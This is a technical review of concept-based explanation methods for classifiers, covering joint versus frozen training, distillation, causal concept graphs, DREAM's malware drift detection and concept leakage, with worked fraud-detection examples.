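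When training can change both scores, it can also reduce cross-entropy by making both more extreme, even for a payment that is uncertain. The loss is 0.67 when both scores are 0.6 but 0.06 when both are 0.99, although the scores agree perfectly in each case. A squared difference, (p − r)², avoids this problem because it is zero whenever the two scores are equal.

A developer can prevent both effects by freezing the classifier, so that training treats p as a fixed number and changes only the explanation. If the branch shares hidden layers with the classifier, the developer has to freeze those as well, because otherwise the concept loss and the agreement loss can still change the classifier through them.

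If the classifier is frozen, a fidelity of, say, 97% means that the concepts can reproduce most decisions of a model the company already uses and has tested. If the concept list leaves out something important, fidelity stays low and the team finds out. With joint training, the 97% describes a new classifier, which may have become easier to explain by making different decisions. A fraud team might well prefer the new classifier, but it would have to test the decisions again, and it couldn't use the new explanations for payments that the old model rejected. Agreement doesn't show that the classifier uses the concepts in either case.

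### Training the classifier and the branch together

Sarkar and colleagues train everything jointly and describe no frozen part. Their model has up to four losses:

1. An image network turns a photograph into features, and its last layer predicts the class. The classification loss compares this prediction with the true class.
2. One extra layer turns the same features into concept scores. A decoder tries to redraw the photograph from these scores, and the reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the original and the copy.
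3. Another extra layer predicts the class from the concept scores. The agreement loss penalises any difference from the classifier's own prediction.
4. If the dataset has concept labels, a concept loss compares the scores with them.

The total is

classification loss + a · reconstruction loss + b · agreement loss + c · concept loss

where a, b and c are weights that the developer chooses, and c = 0 if there are no concept labels.

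The reconstruction loss matters most when the concepts have no labels. Without labels or a reconstruction loss, the branch could satisfy the agreement loss by making each concept a copy of a class, so that one concept just means "cat". The reconstruction loss trains a decoder to redraw the photograph from the concept scores, so the scores have to keep information beyond the class. Sarkar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. When they removed the decoder, the images that most strongly activated a concept no longer had anything obvious in common, although the classifier became slightly more accurate.

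The decoder doesn't fully solve the problem. The CIFAR10 model had ten concepts for ten classes, and even with the decoder, each concept captured features of a single class, so it is unsurprising that the concepts implied the classifier's decision 99.11% of the time. The ImageNet model had 100 concepts for 1,000 classes, so classes had to share concepts, and the concepts implied the classifier's decision 90.22% of the time.

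The table below gives the results in percent. AwA2 is a set of animal photographs with 85 labelled attributes, such as "long neck", and the bird photographs have 312 such attributes.

| Dataset | Concept labels | Classifier accuracy | Accuracy of the decision implied by the concepts | Fidelity | Concept bottleneck's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | No | 91.68 | 90.86 | 99.11 | – |
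| ImageNet | No | 65.09 | 59.73 | 90.22 | – |
| AwA2 | No | 81.04 | 79.29 | 97.84 | – |
| AwA2 | Yes | 85.70 | 83.30 | 97.19 | 81.61 |
| Birds | No | 63.05 | 61.49 | 97.52 | – |
| Birds | Yes | 65.28 | 62.59 | 95.87 | 64.17 |

With concept labels, the classifier was more accurate than the bottleneck by about four points on animals and one on birds. On birds, however, the decision implied by the concepts was less accurate than the bottleneck's, so the advantage came from the classifier's own path, which the explanation doesn't cover. Sarkar and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs, so the one-point difference may be due to chance.

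Concept labels lowered fidelity by 0.65 points on animals and 1.65 on birds. This makes sense because unlabelled concept scores can represent whatever best predicts the classifier's output, while labelled ones must also match what people see in the photograph. Having named concepts may be worth this small drop in fidelity. The labels also raised the classifier's accuracy on animals from 81.04% to 85.70%. The concept loss can only have done this through the shared layers, so adding the explanation changed the classifier.

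When the explanation and the classifier disagreed, the classifier was usually right. On animals with concept labels, they disagreed on 2.81% of images, and the classifier was 2.40 percentage points more accurate overall. That gap can come only from the images on which they disagreed, so the classifier must have been right on at least 85% of those. Its overall accuracy was 85.70%, so it did about as well on the mismatched images as on the others, or better. The same calculation for birds gives at least 65%, which is also about the classifier's overall accuracy. In these experiments, a mismatch was therefore a reason to doubt the explanation but not the decision. A fraud team that wants to warn analysts about mismatches should first check whether this is also true of its own payments.

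When Sarkar and colleagues set the strongly active concepts to zero, the animal branch's accuracy fell by 47 points, compared with 41 for the bottleneck. They take the branch's lower final accuracy as a sign of more faithful explanations, but only the bottleneck's drop shows a change in the model's actual decisions. The size of each drop also depends on how many concepts were above the threshold, so deleting the same number of random concepts would have been a useful control. A researcher could test the classifier itself by painting over a zebra's stripes in the photograph and checking whether the classifier's score and the "stripes" concept both fall.

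For datasets without concept labels, Sarkar and colleagues substituted an extra task, in which they rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the model to predict the angle from the concept scores. On animal images, this raised the accuracy of the decision implied by the concepts from 79.29% to 79.77%, but lowered the classifier's own accuracy from 81.04% to 79.89%. Predicting rotation has no obvious connection to making concepts easier for people to understand, and these figures don't measure whether it does.

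The whole design takes about 1.5 times as much memory and training time as a bottleneck, mainly because of the decoder. After training, the developer can discard the decoder, so predictions take about as long as a bottleneck's.

### Imitating a classifier that stays fixed

Bento and colleagues' method, ConceptDistil, leaves the classifier unchanged and relies on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another. It needs only the classifier's scores, so it doesn't depend on the classifier's internal structure. They applied it to two fraud classifiers, a neural network and a gradient-boosted model built with LightGBM.

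It explains a payment in three steps. A concept model predicts the probability cⱼ that each concept is present. An attention network, which reads the same payment features, gives each concept a weight wⱼ. The explainer then estimates the classifier's score as

r = w₁ · c₁ + … + wₖ · cₖ

The analyst sees which concepts are present and how much each contributes to the score. The training loss is

λ · agreement loss + (1 − λ) · concept loss

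The agreement loss is cross-entropy with the classifier's score as the target, and the concept loss is averaged over the concepts. λ sets the balance between agreement and true concepts, and has no effect on the classifier.

A softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so the estimate is a weighted average of the concept probabilities and always lies between the lowest and the highest. If the concepts score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 and the classifier gives 0.95, no weights can make the estimate match. The estimate can rise above 0.8 only if a concept's score does, whether or not that concept is true of the payment.

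This is likely to happen often. Experts labelled a sample of payments with six concepts, and the most common concept among the frauds, "suspicious delivery", was present in only 31% of them. An accurate concept model will therefore give many frauds low concept scores, and the agreement loss will push these scores up. Bento and colleagues use the term "task contamination" for this effect, in which training the model to imitate the classifier better makes it less accurate on concepts it had already learned.

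The formula also makes every contribution positive, so "good customer history" is listed as adding to the estimated fraud score even when it lowers the estimate by taking weight from a concept with a higher probability. In addition, the attention network receives all the payment's features, so it can do much of the work of matching the classifier by adjusting the weights. Even if one concept always had a probability of 0.9 and another always 0.1, the right weights could produce any estimate between them. A close match with the classifier is therefore weak evidence that the concepts account for its score.

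Bento and colleagues tested two ways to stop contamination. The "no gradient" version trains the concept model and the attention network together but blocks the gradient of the agreement loss from reaching the concept model. The "two-stage" version trains the concept model first and then trains the attention network on its predictions, as in sequential training of a bottleneck. In both versions, the agreement loss can change only the attention weights.

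They trained and tested the explainers on the payments about which the merchant's historical fraud system was least certain, since these most need an explanation. They measured imitation as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two scores, and concepts by mean AUC on 506 expert-labelled payments. They call the imitation measure "fidelity", but the table labels it "score closeness" because it is not the share of matching decisions. All figures are in percent.

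| Explainer | LightGBM: score closeness | LightGBM: concept AUC | Neural network: score closeness | Neural network: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no concepts | 93.31 | – | 98.44 | – |
| Concepts only, no imitation | – | 78.12 | – | 78.12 |
| Standard ConceptDistil | 91.43 | 76.43 | 97.10 | 77.16 |
| No gradient | 87.20 | 76.28 | 95.26 | 77.58 |
| Two-stage | 88.07 | 78.12 | 94.73 | 78.12 |

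Letting the agreement loss's gradient reach the concept model improved the imitation by about two to four points but lowered concept AUC by up to 1.7 points. This trade-off was fairly small, and it did not appear with LightGBM, where blocking the gradient made the imitation worse without improving the concepts. That exception may be noise from the search for settings, since each version had only 50 trials.

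The two-stage version seems better for an analyst. Its concept scores can't change to suit the classifier, and they are the part of the explanation she can check against the file.

LightGBM was harder to imitate than the neural network, which Bento and colleagues attribute to the explainer also being a neural network. Most of the error has little to do with concepts, since the network trained only to imitate was already off by 0.067 on average, compared with 0.086 for the standard version. If many of these uncertain payments had scores near the cut-off, the explanation could often imply the opposite decision to the classifier's, even with a score closeness above 90%.

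Experts labelled 2,643 payments with concepts, and Bento and colleagues used 1,934 of them to train "concept teachers", which are random forests (collections of decision trees). The teachers then labelled 460,000 payments for training the concept model. They could use information that exists only during or after a decision, such as which fraud rules fired and what an analyst decided. On the experts' labels, the teachers reached a mean AUC of 75.72% and the concept model reached 78.12%. The concept model's result is much better than JOEL's with rule-made labels, although the concepts and test payments were different.

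Bento and colleagues also trained about 400 explainers with random settings to see how λ affects the results. Values near 1 gave closer imitations of the classifier, and values near 0 gave better concepts. Most of the best compromises used values around 0.5.

### Adding causes between the concepts

ConceptDistil treats the concepts as separate contributions to a score. But an analyst might think that one concept affects another, for example that a buyer with a long, clean history is less likely to be using a suspicious device. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) adds a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Its last node is the classifier's score.

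The explainer first predicts a number for each concept that stands for the part its causes don't explain. It then follows the arrows. The raw score of each concept is its own part plus a constant, plus the weighted raw scores of its causes. The estimate of the classifier's score has the same form, except that it has no part of its own. The loss is

agreement loss + β · concept loss + γ · independence loss

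The independence loss penalizes dependence between the concepts' own parts. To compute it, a second network learns to distinguish real combinations of these parts from shuffled ones. If the network can't tell them apart, the parts are close to independent. If the parts remain dependent, something outside the graph is probably affecting several concepts, and calculations of what would happen if one concept changed become unreliable.

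The graph shows indirect effects. Suppose its arrows have weights of −1 from "good customer history" to the fraud score, −0.5 from history to "suspicious device", and 1.5 from device to the fraud score. If history's raw score falls by 1, the fraud score rises by 1 directly. The device score also rises by 0.5, which adds another 0.75 to the fraud score. An explanation without the graph could not represent that 0.75. In a real example, Moreira and colleagues show that the absence of a good history made several suspicious concepts more likely.

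They compute each concept's effect by setting the concept to a high or low value and recalculating the score. They call the result the total effect, but they describe the last step as keeping all the other concepts fixed. If the program does exactly that, it leaves out effects like the 0.75, which were the reason for having the graph.

The method needs a graph as input, which experts can draw or an algorithm can infer from data. Moreira and colleagues tried three such algorithms, plus a trivial graph in which every concept points only to the score. Their explainer learns how strong the arrows are, but it doesn't learn whether they belong there. The interventions change the explainer but leave the classifier unchanged.

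Moreira and colleagues trained 2,400 explainers for classifiers of payments and of birds (warbler or not). The table gives the test results, in percent, for the two neural network classifiers, using the same measure of score closeness as before.

| Explainer | Birds: concept accuracy | Birds: score closeness | Payments: concept accuracy | Payments: score closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph, same weights for every case | 75.44 | 94.30 | 82.58 | 96.62 |
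| Causal graph, different weights for each case | 75.11 | 98.79 | 82.45 | 99.27 |
| Bottleneck trained to imitate the classifier | 75.52 | 93.90 | 82.57 | 96.19 |
| Imitation only, no concepts | – | 96.33 | – | 97.86 |

The version with different weights for each case matches the classifier best. Moreira and colleagues attribute its higher fidelity to the fact that it uses the classifier's score, the value it is supposed to predict, to set the weights. Given that score, an explainer can always find weights that reproduce it, so the 99.27% fidelity is not evidence that the concepts account for the score.

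The version with fixed weights is the better test because it doesn't receive the score. It did about as well as a bottleneck trained to imitate the same classifier, with differences within or close to the spread across the hyperparameter search. The causal graph therefore describes how the concepts affect each other but doesn't measurably improve the match. The independence loss made little difference to either measure.

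Both measures also need to be compared with a baseline. Warblers make up about 13% of the bird photographs. If the classifier's scores have a similar average, an explainer that always output 0 would have a score closeness of about 87%. In Bento and colleagues' expert-labelled payments, the six concepts were present 18% of the time on average, so a model that never reported any concept would be right in about 82% of its judgements. The payments in the two experiments appear to come from the same retailer. If the concepts were similarly rare in both, the 82.58% in the table is hardly better than the result of never reporting a concept.

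### Running the classifier on a reconstruction

All these explainers make their own decision from the concepts and compare it with the classifier's. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024), which deals with malicious Android apps, instead runs the classifier a second time, on a copy of the app rebuilt from its concepts.

They aim to deal with concept drift, in which the relation between the data and the right answers changes over time, for instance because criminals write new kinds of malware. The "concept" here is what the classifier has to learn, such as what makes an app malicious, not a named concept. According to *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), the F1 score of a classifier trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Fraud changes in the same way, so a payments company has a similar problem.

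DREAM detects apps that the classifier no longer handles well, so that analysts can label them and the company can retrain the classifier. It contains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an app's features into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the features from them. Some of the numbers stand for named behaviours, such as "remote control" or "ransom", and the rest have no names. Two of DREAM's four losses are standard. One penalises poor reconstructions, and the other keeps apps from different malware families apart. The third loss connects the named behaviours to their labels, and the fourth connects the reconstruction to the classifier.

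The concept presence loss is a concept loss that can cope with missing labels:

−Σⱼ mⱼ · [ sⱼ · log(cⱼ) + (1 − sⱼ) · log(1 − cⱼ) ]

As before, sⱼ is the label and cⱼ the predicted probability. The new factor, mⱼ, is 1 if the label is known and 0 if it is missing. When a threat report doesn't mention whether an app sends text messages, that behaviour adds nothing to the loss, whatever the network predicts. The same factor would have helped with JOEL's fraud labels, which counted a concept as absent whenever no rule fired.

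The concept reliability loss is an agreement loss. Let M(x) be the classifier's probabilities for the original app and M(x̂) those for the reconstruction. Adding over the malware families i, the loss is

−Σᵢ M(x)ᵢ · log( M(x̂)ᵢ )

Suppose there are two families, and the classifier assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the original input. If it assigns the same probabilities for the reconstruction, the loss is 0.33. If it assigns 0.3 and 0.7 instead, the loss is 1.12, because the autoencoder has left out information that the classifier relies on.

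The classifier stays frozen while the autoencoder trains, but gradients still pass back through it to the reconstruction and then into the autoencoder. The classifier must therefore be a neural network or another model that supports backpropagation, whereas ConceptDistil needs only the classifier's scores.

This approach avoids a weakness of imitation, since the comparison uses the classifier's own path. But the reconstruction also draws on the numbers without names. If those numbers hold everything the classifier needs, the classifier will give the copy the right family even if every named behaviour is wrong. He and colleagues say that a low reliability loss preserves the original concept representations, but it shows only that the full list of numbers preserves what the classifier uses, not that the behaviours an analyst can read are correct.

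### Finding unfamiliar apps

DREAM flags an app if the classifier has low confidence in its prediction, or if the classifier's output changes when it is given the app's reconstruction instead. To test DREAM, He and colleagues took two malware datasets with eight families each, left one family out of training at a time, and checked whether the detector gave apps from the missing family higher scores. They compared it with three other detectors: one that uses only the classifier's confidence; Transcendent, which compares the classifier's uncertainty on an app with its uncertainty on training apps; and CADE, an autoencoder that does not use the classifier.

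Averaged over both datasets and three classifiers, DREAM's AUC was 11.5% higher than Transcendent's, 12.0% higher than CADE's and 13.6% higher than the confidence score's. These are relative gains, not percentage points. CADE did about as well as DREAM on the simplest classifier, but its performance dropped on the more complex ones, which supports the idea that a detector should take account of the classifier it is used with.

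He and colleagues also tested how well DREAM detects the classifier's mistakes when the classifier only has to separate malicious from harmless apps. DREAM had an average AUC of 0.791, compared with 0.667 for the best existing detector, HCC. When they modified HCC to use the original classifier and a better measure of uncertainty, its AUC rose to 0.731. About half of DREAM's lead over HCC can therefore be achieved without DREAM's named behaviours. The other half may come partly from those behaviours, but the two detectors also differ in several other ways.

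When DREAM flags an app, it can also identify which behaviours make the app unfamiliar. It searches for a set of concept values to replace with those of a typical app from the predicted family, so that the altered app no longer looks unusual. After these replacements, an app looked more normal than 39% of the training apps in its predicted family. Choosing the concepts at random gave 14%, and CADE's method applied to the same concepts gave 35%.

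### Retraining with corrected explanations

After DREAM flags some apps, the analyst corrects each app's family and list of behaviours. Training now updates the previously frozen classifier along with the autoencoder, so the reliability loss can change either one. The classifier may come to agree with the reconstructions because the autoencoder has improved or because the classifier has moved towards what the autoencoder can express. The second change may be welcome here, since the classifier was failing on the new apps anyway. But agreement after retraining is evidence only about the updated classifier.

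He and colleagues compared this with ordinary retraining, which uses only the corrected families. The table gives each updated classifier's accuracy after 20 and 100 labelled apps. DREBIN uses a list of permissions and suspicious commands, MAMADROID uses patterns of calls to the phone's software, and DAMD uses the app's raw instructions.

| Classifier and dataset | 20 apps: ordinary | 20 apps: DREAM | 100 apps: ordinary | 100 apps: DREAM |
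|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, older malware | 0.497 | 0.905 | 0.901 | 0.973 |
| DREBIN, newer malware | 0.336 | 0.913 | 0.892 | 0.981 |
| MAMADROID, older malware | 0.435 | 0.736 | 0.805 | 0.853 |
| MAMADROID, newer malware | 0.626 | 0.725 | 0.811 | 0.829 |
| DAMD, older malware | 0.684 | 0.820 | 0.872 | 0.941 |
| DAMD, newer malware | 0.497 | 0.707 | 0.778 | 0.809 |

DREAM was more accurate in every row. He and colleagues highlight that it needs 80% fewer labelled apps to reach an accuracy of 0.9, which is true for DREBIN on the older malware (20 apps instead of 100). For the other two classifiers, the reduction was less than 60% on both datasets, because DREAM with 40 labelled apps was still less accurate than ordinary retraining with 100.

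They also gave some of the labelled apps the wrong family, to imitate analysts' mistakes. With 50 labelled apps and 10% of the labels wrong, DREAM's accuracy was 0.959, compared with 0.772 for ordinary retraining. DREAM did better with 6% of the labels wrong (0.976) than with none (0.956). Wrong labels shouldn't help, so differences of about two points in these results are probably due to chance.

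The analysts in these experiments were apparently simulated, since He and colleagues don't mention any human participants. The family labels were already in the datasets, and the behaviours came from threat reports about each family, so a program could have supplied both. Every app in a family seems to have been given the same list of behaviours, even if a particular app did only some of them.

This makes it harder to tell how much work a company's analysts would save. The experiments count labelled apps rather than hours, and an analyst who has to correct a list of ten behaviours as well as the family will spend longer on each app, unless she can copy the list from a report on a family she has already recognised. If the behaviours follow from the family, correcting them gives the classifier no information about the individual app. In that case, part of DREAM's advantage may come from training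 the classifier and the autoencoder together, which a company could do without asking its analysts to correct explanations.

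## Can a model satisfy both losses and still give a misleading explanation?

A model can satisfy both the concept loss and the classification loss and still give a misleading explanation. Neither loss penalises leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond its concept. If the score for "suspicious email" also depends on the delivery country, a concept bottleneck can reject a payment because of the country, while the explanation the analyst sees mentions only the email. A network can also infer a concept from the wrong evidence, or get concepts wrong while still making every decision correctly.

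### A leak that costs almost nothing

In a training set where half the payments are fraudulent, experts might mark "suspicious email" on 60% of the fraudulent payments and 60% of the honest ones, which would make the concept useless for detecting fraud. If the features also don't predict which payments the experts marked, the network gets the lowest concept loss by scoring every payment 0.60.

Now suppose it scores fraudulent payments 0.61 and honest ones 0.59, because its hidden layers have picked up some other sign of fraud. For a score c, the average concept loss is

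−[ 0.6 · log(c) + 0.4 · log(1 − c) ]

| Score | Average concept loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67301 | – |
| 0.61 | 0.67322 | 0.00021 |
| 0.59 | 0.67322 | 0.00021 |

The loss increases by about 0.0002 nats per payment (a nat is the unit of information when the logarithms are natural). The increase is small because the loss is lowest at 0.60 and its curve is flat there. Moving a small distance d from the minimum adds about d² / (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), which is 0.0001 / 0.48 when d is 0.01.

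The decision layer can multiply the concept score by 500 and subtract 300. Every fraudulent payment then gets a raw score of 5 and every honest one −5, and the classification loss falls from 0.693 to 0.007. That reduction is about 3,300 times the increase in concept loss, so the leak lowers the total loss unless α is below about 0.0003. Even a lower α may not prevent the leak, because halving the gap in concept scores cuts the increase in concept loss to a quarter, and the decision layer can double its weights to compensate. In practice, training may not reach such large weights, and many developers penalise them.

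The analyst sees "suspicious email: probably present" for both kinds of payment. Concept accuracy is 60% with or without the leak, and the AUC is 0.5. A calibration check would have to distinguish a rate of 0.60 from a score of 0.61. Even with 9,600 labelled payments, the margin of error would be one percentage point, as large as the difference itself, and the fraud experiments had at most 2,643.

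Correcting the concept exposes the leak. If an expert replaces each score with the true value, 1 or 0, the raw decision score becomes 200 or −300. The classifier then rejects every payment with a suspicious email and approves all the others, and the accuracy of its decisions falls from 100% to 50%.

### The experiments of 2021

Margeloiu found a similar effect in knee X-rays by training bottlenecks with a single concept each and comparing them with a decision layer that received the true value of the same concept. The table shows the error in the arthritis grade, with the one-concept results averaged over the ten concepts.

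| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint model graded almost as well with any one of the ten concepts as with all ten, so that one concept's score must have encoded much of the grade itself.

The sequential model also had a slightly lower error than was possible with the true concept values, although its concept predictor was trained without grades. Margeloiu treats the two as similar, but for one concept the difference was 0.09.

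In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that sequential training leaks information. They trained a model to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were false for every image, so the predictions should have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 69% of the time.

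This happens because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may lie closer to the boundary than a 0, and the decision layer can use that difference even when both scores mean "absent". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the concept predictor as a projection of the data onto a few directions, which preserves some of the data's structure. The training doesn't have to encourage this.

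Mahinpei and colleagues found the same pattern in other sequential models. The meaningless concepts in the table record only which side of a random plane an image falls on.

| Task | Accuracy with true concepts | Accuracy with predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, three concepts | 74.5% | 95.9% |
| Odd or even, 1 meaningless concept | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| Odd or even, 100 meaningless concepts | 78.3% | 92.4% |

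Mahinpei and colleagues also tested joint training with a missing concept. In their data, the answer is yes if at least two of three independent concepts are true. Any two concepts determine the answer when they agree but leave it undetermined when they differ, so a model using only two can't exceed 75% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit at about 83%, which is too high. Their joint bottleneck had only two concepts and was right over 90% of the time. Its AUC was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the true values of those two concepts.

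These tasks are artificial, particularly the one without any 4s or 5s, but they undermine a common way of interpreting concept models. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even if the score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremors themselves may not.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a concept's score reveals about the decision with how much its true label does. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

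CTL = [ I(score; decision) − I(label; decision) ] / H(decision)

H is the uncertainty about the decision, and I is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know the score or the label. Negative values count as zero, and the results are averaged over the concepts. In the worked case, the score determines the decision and the label gives no information about it, so CTL is 1, the maximum. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), is high when two concepts' scores predict each other better than their labels predict each other.

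Parisini and colleagues show why ordinary accuracy figures are not enough. They selected pairs of models that looked equally good, then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The last column shows how far each model's accuracy then fell below that of a decision layer trained on true concepts.

| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Decision accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
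| Synthetic table | Passes probabilities | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Synthetic table | Passes raw scores | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| 3D shapes | Concept weight 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3D shapes | Concept weight 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both models of 3D shapes had perfect scores, but one was wrong about two-thirds of the time when given the true concepts. CTL and ICL both correctly identified the leakier model in each pair. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for 3D shapes, so CTL is an informative but imperfect predictor.

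Leakage was higher with a low concept weight and with raw scores. It also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from the list, and in 7 of 9 when the decision layer was too simple for the task. Raising the concept weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, as the worked case would suggest. The result for simple decision layers matters to fraud teams that want a readable weighted sum. If a good history is reassuring only when the device is familiar, a weighted sum can't express that, and the concept scores may encode it instead.

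CTL can overstate the problem because yes-or-no labels don't record degree. Two emails may both be labeled suspicious even when one is far worse than the other. If the worse emails get higher scores and are more often fraudulent, CTL counts the difference as leakage, even though an analyst would consider the scores good.

The subtraction can also hide leakage. If a badly trained score loses some of the concept's own information about fraud and gains the same amount from the delivery country, CTL is zero. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids this by measuring how much information the score adds once the yes-or-no concept is known. The result still depends on the tool used to estimate it. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affects the stability of their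 own measure and that boosted decision trees are the most reliable.

A low leakage score can also mean that the model doesn't use its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based model had the lowest leakage of four designs, with a CTL of 0.0017, because it predicts the decision from the image instead of from its concepts. Those concepts would not help an analyst understand the decision.

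### Concepts inferred from the wrong evidence

A concept score can be correct even when the model bases it on the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, to see which pixels bird models used for each concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise found that the highlighted regions generally don't match what a person would point to. Concepts with similar scores, such as a brown back and a striped breast, often had similar maps. Anyone who saw only one of these maps might conclude the model had used the right evidence.

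Saliency maps are unreliable, and Margeloiu suspects that existing methods may not suit concept models. Later work cites *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) as evidence that concept scores do not always depend on where a concept is located in the input.

The bird labels probably encourage networks to predict concepts without using the relevant part of the image. In the version Margeloiu used, every training photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels. A network that recognises the species by its head can therefore predict the wing pattern correctly, and so reduce its concept loss, even if the wing is out of the picture.

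The same could happen with payments. If people who use odd email addresses also tend to use suspicious devices, a network can infer "suspicious email" from the device. An analyst who checks the address will usually agree, but the explanation will be wrong when an honest customer with an ordinary address buys from an unusual device. Training the decision layer separately doesn't help, because the fault is in how the network predicts the concept. Margeloiu's independent models had the same problem.

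### Wrong concepts that give right decisions

A network can also predict false concepts that happen to lead to the right decision, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. (Some use "shortcut" for leakage too, but a reasoning shortcut needs no hidden information.)

Suppose the decision layer applies a fixed rule and rejects a payment if exactly one of the concepts "foreign card" and "foreign buyer" is true. A network that reports both concepts backwards will still get every decision right.

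| True: card, buyer | Decision | Other report with the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Home, home | Approve | Foreign, foreign |
| Foreign, home | Reject | Home, foreign |
| Home, foreign | Reject | Foreign, home |
| Foreign, foreign | Approve | Home, home |

For each of the four true combinations of concepts, two reports give the right decision. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 ways to report the concepts without a wrong decision, and only one of them is correct for every combination. There are more if the decision layer can learn its own rule.

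Concept labels rule out some misleading explanations, but only for the combinations of concepts they cover. If no labelled payment has both a foreign card and a foreign buyer, the network can describe such payments as having a home card and a home buyer, and still have zero classification loss on all payments and zero concept loss on the labelled ones. Few fraud datasets have expert labels for more than a few thousand payments, so some combinations are likely to be missing. A stolen account with a good history and a suspicious device could easily be one of them.

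Leakage measures can miss this error. A network that outputs both concepts reversed has a CTL of zero, because a reversed concept carries exactly as much information about the decision as the true one. Only a comparison with expert labels will show the error. The label-free bird model had a similar fault, since its concepts were not good even though it predicted species well.

### Yes-or-no concepts and separate training

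The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each score to yes or no before the decision layer receives it. In the worked case, 0.61 and 0.59 both become "present" and the leak disappears. Havasi and colleagues proposed this design in 2022, along with an autoregressive version that models how the concepts depend on one another. Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in yes-or-no models on any dataset they tried.

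Their yes-or-no models also used independent training, however, and rounding alone doesn't prevent leakage. If a concept is true of 50% of cases, a jointly trained network can score fraudulent payments 0.51 and honest ones 0.49, again raising the concept loss by only about 0.0002 nats. Rounding turns these scores into "present" and "absent", so the rounded concept still fully separates fraudulent payments from honest ones.

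In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) retested the autoregressive version. They left some known attributes off the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about these attributes the concept scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts already revealed. On pictures of simple objects, the scores removed 28.2% of it, almost the same as in an ordinary bottleneck (28.1%). But decision accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.2%, which suggests that rounding kept the extra information from reaching the decision layer, even though the underlying scores still contained it.

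Mahinpei and colleagues are more pessimistic, because 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts were enough to classify digits as odd or even with 78.3% accuracy. However, the classifier used the concepts' true values, so the information came from the labels rather than from a leak. A very long list of concepts can describe almost anything, but an analyst could still check each one.

The drawback of rounding is that the decision layer receives the same value for 0.51 and 0.99. Rounding also can't make up for a missing concept. When Parisini and colleagues shortened the concept lists, the accuracy of a decision layer trained on the true concepts fell from nearly 1 to between 0.655 and 0.840.

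Separate training works only in its independent form. Sequential training failed the digit test because the decision layer learned from the predicted scores and could exploit any information in them. An independently trained decision layer learns from the true concept labels, so it can't learn to exploit those scores. In Margeloiu's results, it did about as well with one predicted concept as with the true value, as we would expect without leakage. The drawback is that it hasn't learned to allow for the concept predictor's mistakes.

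### Extra channels and the case for some leakage

If leakage makes up for missing concepts, a separate channel for whatever the list omits might keep it out of the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on their three-concept data, naming two concepts and adding an extra unit for the third. They then measured how well the scores for the two named concepts predicted the third, where 0.5 would mean not at all.

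| Bottleneck | AUC for the third concept |
|---|---|
| All three concepts labelled | About 0.65 |
| Two labelled, no spare unit | About 0.75 |
| Two labelled, one spare unit | About 0.69 |

They consider the remedy a failure because the spare unit didn't consistently represent the missing concept. But it removed more than half of the extra leakage that the incomplete concept list had caused. A spare unit can therefore reduce leakage through the named concepts, but it adds an input that the analyst can't read.

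Concept embedding models give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests on simple objects, these lists revealed more about the omitted attributes than an ordinary network did (43.2% against 35.0%). Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which such a model kept its accuracy on birds after its developers removed up to 90% of the concepts, so its predictions can't have depended much on the named concepts.

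Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that developers should accept some leakage because concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that can use only the listed concepts will often be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still responds well when someone corrects its concepts. To achieve this, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to make good decisions when every concept has its true value.

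This would rule out the worked case, in which true corrections ruined the decisions. But it sets a standard for how a model responds to corrections, and an analyst has nothing to correct when the email really is suspicious but the delivery country caused the rejection. Parisini and colleagues also found that concept embedding models can respond well to corrections despite severe leakage.

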